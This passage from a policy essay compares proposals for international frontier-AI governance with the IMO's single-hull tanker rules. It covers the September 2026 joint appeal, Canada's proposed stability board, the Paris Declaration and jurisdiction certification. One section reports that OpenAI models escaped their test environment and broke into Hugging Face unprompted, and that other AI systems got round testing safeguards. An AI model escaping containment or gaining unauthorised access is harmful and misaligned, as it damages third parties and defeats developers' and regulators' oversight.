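- *An industry that wanted one rule.* Intertanko disputed the dates but preferred a world timetable to several regional ones.

- *A disaster with a public.* Voters had seen the oil on their beaches.

- *A powerful sponsor.* The government or bloc asking for the rule controlled ports that many owners could not afford to lose.

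AI has no equivalent of MARPOL, but it has a partial version of everything else on the list. However, the most powerful potential sponsor currently opposes the idea.

### Bodies that discuss AI

Several international bodies work on AI, but none has a treaty on frontier models or a quick way to make one. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima Process. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it sets general principles and includes no test that models must pass. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments.

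The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026 and heard from the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

Two standards organisations, ISO and IEC, published a standard in 2023 on how companies should manage their AI systems. Companies choose whether to follow it, though a government can make such a standard binding by referring to it in a law. National AI safety institutes formed a network in 2024, with the United States among its founders. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no power over developers, but it could make technical comparisons for AI, as the IMO's technical groups did for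 tankers when they compared how much oil different hull designs would lose.

MARPOL's amendment procedure might be too slow for AI. An amendment needs at least 22 months from proposal to entry into force. Suppose governments used this procedure to set a threshold, measured in training computation, that only the largest models exceeded on the day of the proposal. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, they would be about thirteen times larger by the time the threshold applied (4 to the power 22/12). The treaty would probably have to let a technical committee adjust such numbers within weeks, and governments may not want to give a committee that much control.

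### What governments have proposed

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They call for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

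The appeal contains no dates or draft rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries the next day and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India had not signed. In 2003, all 15 EU member states backed one proposal at the IMO, whereas only eight of today's 27 signed the AI appeal in their own names on the first day. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, however, and other leaders could still join.

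Canada wants to create a new body called the Technology Stability Board. AI minister Evan Solomon said it would evaluate AI models before companies released them, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested modeling it on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, coordinates their work and promotes common policies, according to an FSB notice (2026). In the same notice, its chair, Andrew Bailey, urged governments to make the safe release of AI models a priority.

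Canada would still have much to negotiate, as a comparison with the Financial Stability Board (FSB) shows. The FSB has no treaty behind it and does not approve any bank's products, and its members carry out its policies through their own laws. A board that tested AI models before release would need developers to hand them over, and developers could refuse unless some government passed a law requiring them to cooperate.

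When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to Canadian legislation and a $150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). The government seems to have become more impatient since. On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that something had to be in place very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to back the board.

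On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised to be able to shut a model down, including during training and internal use, stages that the EU's AI Act may not cover.

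The signatories were vaguer about institutions. They recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Britain, Japan and France signed, but the United States, China and Germany did not.

### A text and an industry

The EU's Code of Practice is probably the closest thing to a draft international text. Most leading American developers have signed at least its safety chapter, and a company can use one framework based on it in every country. The Paris signatories want to build on existing frameworks, which presumably include the Code.

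But the Code describes how companies should set and check their own risk limits, whereas the text that the United States took to the IMO in 1990 specified what shipyards should build. Delegates could therefore argue about whether a gap of 2 metres was enough or whether a mid-deck would do as well. Governments might agree fairly easily to make the Code's procedure a world standard while still disagreeing about which models are too dangerous to release.

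AI companies have less reason than shipowners did to ask for a single rule, because the rules now in force are similar enough that one set of documents can largely satisfy several governments.

That could change if governments demanded different tests before release, or if one blocked a model that another had approved. Some companies already want more consistency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Declaration, though Google, Meta and xAI did not. In the United States, complaints about a patchwork of rules have mostly concerned state laws, and a single federal law would resolve them without any international agreement.

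### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) explains how market access could enforce a world standard. It proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for how governments oversee AI developers. The organization would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or models, so a country whose regulator met those standards would get a certificate covering all its developers.

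Other countries would then enforce certification by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips that developers need. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its certificate.

The plan borrows from the IMO, the aviation agency ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Aviation is the clearest example of how it would work. ICAO sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses governments against those standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States.

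Certification would address a weakness in the tanker system. The IMO had no certificate to revoke when a country supervised its ships badly, so port inspectors had to find substandard ships one at a time.

Suppose a car maker in an uncertified country uses a locally trained model to design its brakes. The AI Act would not apply if nobody offered the model in Europe, but under the certification plan European customs would turn away the cars. The car maker could buy its AI from a certified country or press its government to set up a proper regulator, and either choice would spread the standard. The plan goes further than a port ban, since ports in the 1990s did not refuse oil for having once travelled in a single hull.

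But nobody can tell from a finished car which model helped design it, so customs officers would have to trust paperwork. An exporter could also challenge the ban at the World Trade Organization.

Trager and colleagues' plan could push a small country to regulate its AI developers, but it would be hardest to use against the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. If the United States stayed outside, certified countries would have to refuse goods and software made with American models, including many that their own companies use every day.

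### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. No person had directed the intrusion. Brando Benifei, who had led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

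Governments reacted within weeks. The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers in August. On 16 September von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). The joint appeal five days later mentioned AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It named no company, and it referred to more than one case, since an Anthropic model had also got into outside organisations.

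The table compares the intrusion with the Prestige spill.

| | Prestige, 2002 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the public saw | Oil on more than a thousand beaches | A company's account of what its models had done |
| Direct victims | Coastal communities with no say over the ship | A software company |
| How people knew the cause | Rescuers and reporters watched the ship break up | OpenAI confirmed it |
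| Remedy to hand | Keep heavy oil out of single hulls | None that governments agreed on |
| First official proposal with dates | EU phase-out, about five weeks later | None at international level by early December |

The biggest difference between oil spills and AI incidents is that AI incidents are harder to attribute. Nobody could hide a wrecked tanker or the oil that came ashore, but an intrusion by an AI agent may look like the work of human hackers, and often only the developer has the records that would show otherwise. A duty to report incidents therefore matters more for AI than it did for oil, because without one the public may never learn that there was a disaster. For the same reason, governments may be judging the danger from a small and uneven sample of cases.

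The intrusion also lacked the kind of victim who can press an issue for years, as residents of Galician fishing towns could by voting, marching and suing. Hugging Face and the company whose models attacked it are in the same industry, and both signed the Paris Declaration in November.

Still, an incident may not have to resemble an oil spill to lead to a rule, since the IMO's strict sulphur cap followed no single accident. AI incidents can also happen again much sooner than major spills. Virkkunen warned that they are often international and likely to recur, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

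### Possible sponsors

The same Financial Times report describes a renewed European push for a global AI agreement. The EU had failed to persuade President Trump, but hoped agreement would be easier after the midterm elections, in which voters' worries about AI and data centres had helped the Democrats. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expected it to take time. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker an agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20, although the UK did not join the September appeal when it launched.

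Trump rejected global regulation of AI on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he opposed "any form of robust regulation" and said "we won't allow that to happen", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. The remarks that reporters circulated included no new order or threat.

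Trump's government also wants other countries to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", and an executive order of 29 September defines the new term as covering everything the old one did. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, objects that a word for every AI system cannot mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks. This could become a practical problem for negotiators. In 2003 the IMO's members argued about whether heavy crude began at 900 or 945 kilograms per cubic metre, but they agreed on what density meant.

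At the same summit, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he also asked for the United States and China to coordinate on security risks. Castillo and Kurtenbach write that he and other Asian leaders want AI to be shared fairly as well as regulated.

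It is hard to tell how much China would accept. It had not signed the September appeal at its launch or the Paris Declaration, and much of Xi's message to the summit was about growth and the wider use of AI. In the talks on ship carbon, China publicly supported the draft, then voted for the delay. Even if China wants cooperation, it may want terms that don't restrict its own developers, or that ease American controls on advanced chips.

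### Four paths

A national AI rule could become an international standard the way either the American or the European tanker rules did. A great power could also block it, or a smaller group of countries could go ahead without the rest. The table shows what each path would need.

| Path | Precedent | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| An American law comes first | Double hulls, 1990–1992 | Congress passes a frontier law, and the administration asks other countries to adopt something similar |
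| A European law comes first | Faster phase-outs, 2000–2003 | The Commission restricts a model or makes a believable threat to, and a forum is ready to negotiate |
| A great power blocks | Ship carbon, 2025–2026 | The opponent is willing to put pressure on other governments, and they need its consent or fear its reprisals |
| Willing states go ahead | The Paris MOU, 1982 | Members agree on common tests, and together they are a market that developers will not give up |

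A strict federal AI law would give American developers a reason to want their foreign rivals under the same rule. DeSombre found firms with a similar motive behind American import restrictions. The United States took its double-hull requirement to the IMO three months after it became law. If one of the AI bills now before Congress became law, other governments would have an official American text to negotiate over, which they currently lack.

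Congress might also stop at a national law. If that law already covered most of the leading models, the United States would have little to gain from a treaty, and it can use export controls on foreign rivals instead of negotiating with them. Joining a new treaty would also take the votes of 67 senators. The United States needed no such vote in 1992, because it was already a party to MARPOL, yet it still opted out of the tanker rule it had proposed. Foreign governments might reasonably ask whether it would do the same with an AI rule.

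An international AI standard could start with a European law. In March 2000 the Commission had only proposed a faster phase-out of single-hull tankers, and the IMO still adopted a faster timetable thirteen months later. The AI Act is already in force, and if the Commission used its power to have a model withdrawn even once, every developer would see what that power meant in practice. Companies facing a European test that differed from California's, or from a future federal one, would have a better reason to ask for a common test than they have now.

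In 2001, tanker owners could take their complaint to the IMO, which had a committee meeting scheduled, but AI companies would be more likely to take theirs to the US government. The EU withdrew its charge on intercontinental flights in 2012 after foreign governments threatened to retaliate, and American tariffs could hurt the EU far more than protests from Malta or Russia did in 2003. A milder approach would avoid that conflict but put less pressure on anyone to negotiate. If Virkkunen is right that European and American protections differ little in practice, developers can accept both.

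The United States could block an AI treaty by refusing to join, because the agreement would then miss most of the companies it was meant for. It could also threaten tariffs and visa restrictions, as it did over the Net-Zero Framework, the IMO's plan to cut carbon emissions from ships. Opponents of that framework had to win a vote because the IMO had a finished text and a date for adopting it. No AI treaty has reached that stage, so its opponents do not yet have to do anything. Even after a treaty took effect, the United States might be able to block changes to it. MARPOL lets countries with half the world's tonnage block an amendment, and under a similar test based on computing power, the United States might need few allies or none.

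Opposition may be less determined this time. The shipping plan would have charged companies for their emissions every year, whereas testing models and reporting incidents would cost AI companies little. The White House has already persuaded large developers to accept outside auditors, so it objects more to foreigners imposing checks than to the checks themselves. A veto would also leave the EU and California laws in force. When the United States opted out of the hull rules, the other members adopted them anyway, though few of the ships covered were American.

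Willing states could set common AI rules without a treaty. The Paris MOU began that way, and other regions later copied it. Governments that signed the September appeal could agree on common tests, accept each other's results and refuse models that failed, without needing American or Chinese votes. Bello wants Canada and the EU to jointly demand to see unreleased models, and on 30 October the two promised to coordinate more closely in the G7 and G20 (Canada and European Union, 2026).

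Countries would have more influence over developers if they adopted the same rule. Suppose a training rule would cost a developer 20 percent of its worldwide profit, and the EU provides 15 percent of that profit. If the EU acts alone and accepts no cheaper fix, such as a filter for European users, the developer does better by leaving the EU market. If Canada, Japan and the UK adopt the same rule and together provide another 10 percent, leaving all four markets would cost 25 percent, so the developer follows the rule.

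But Paris MOU inspectors enforced rules that the IMO had already written. A group of willing states would have to write its own rules, and its membership is still changing. Only five of the nine governments that signed in Paris had been among the first signatories in September. Members would also need early access to the models. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not get early access to Mythos 5, and American export controls may sometimes prevent the company from giving it.
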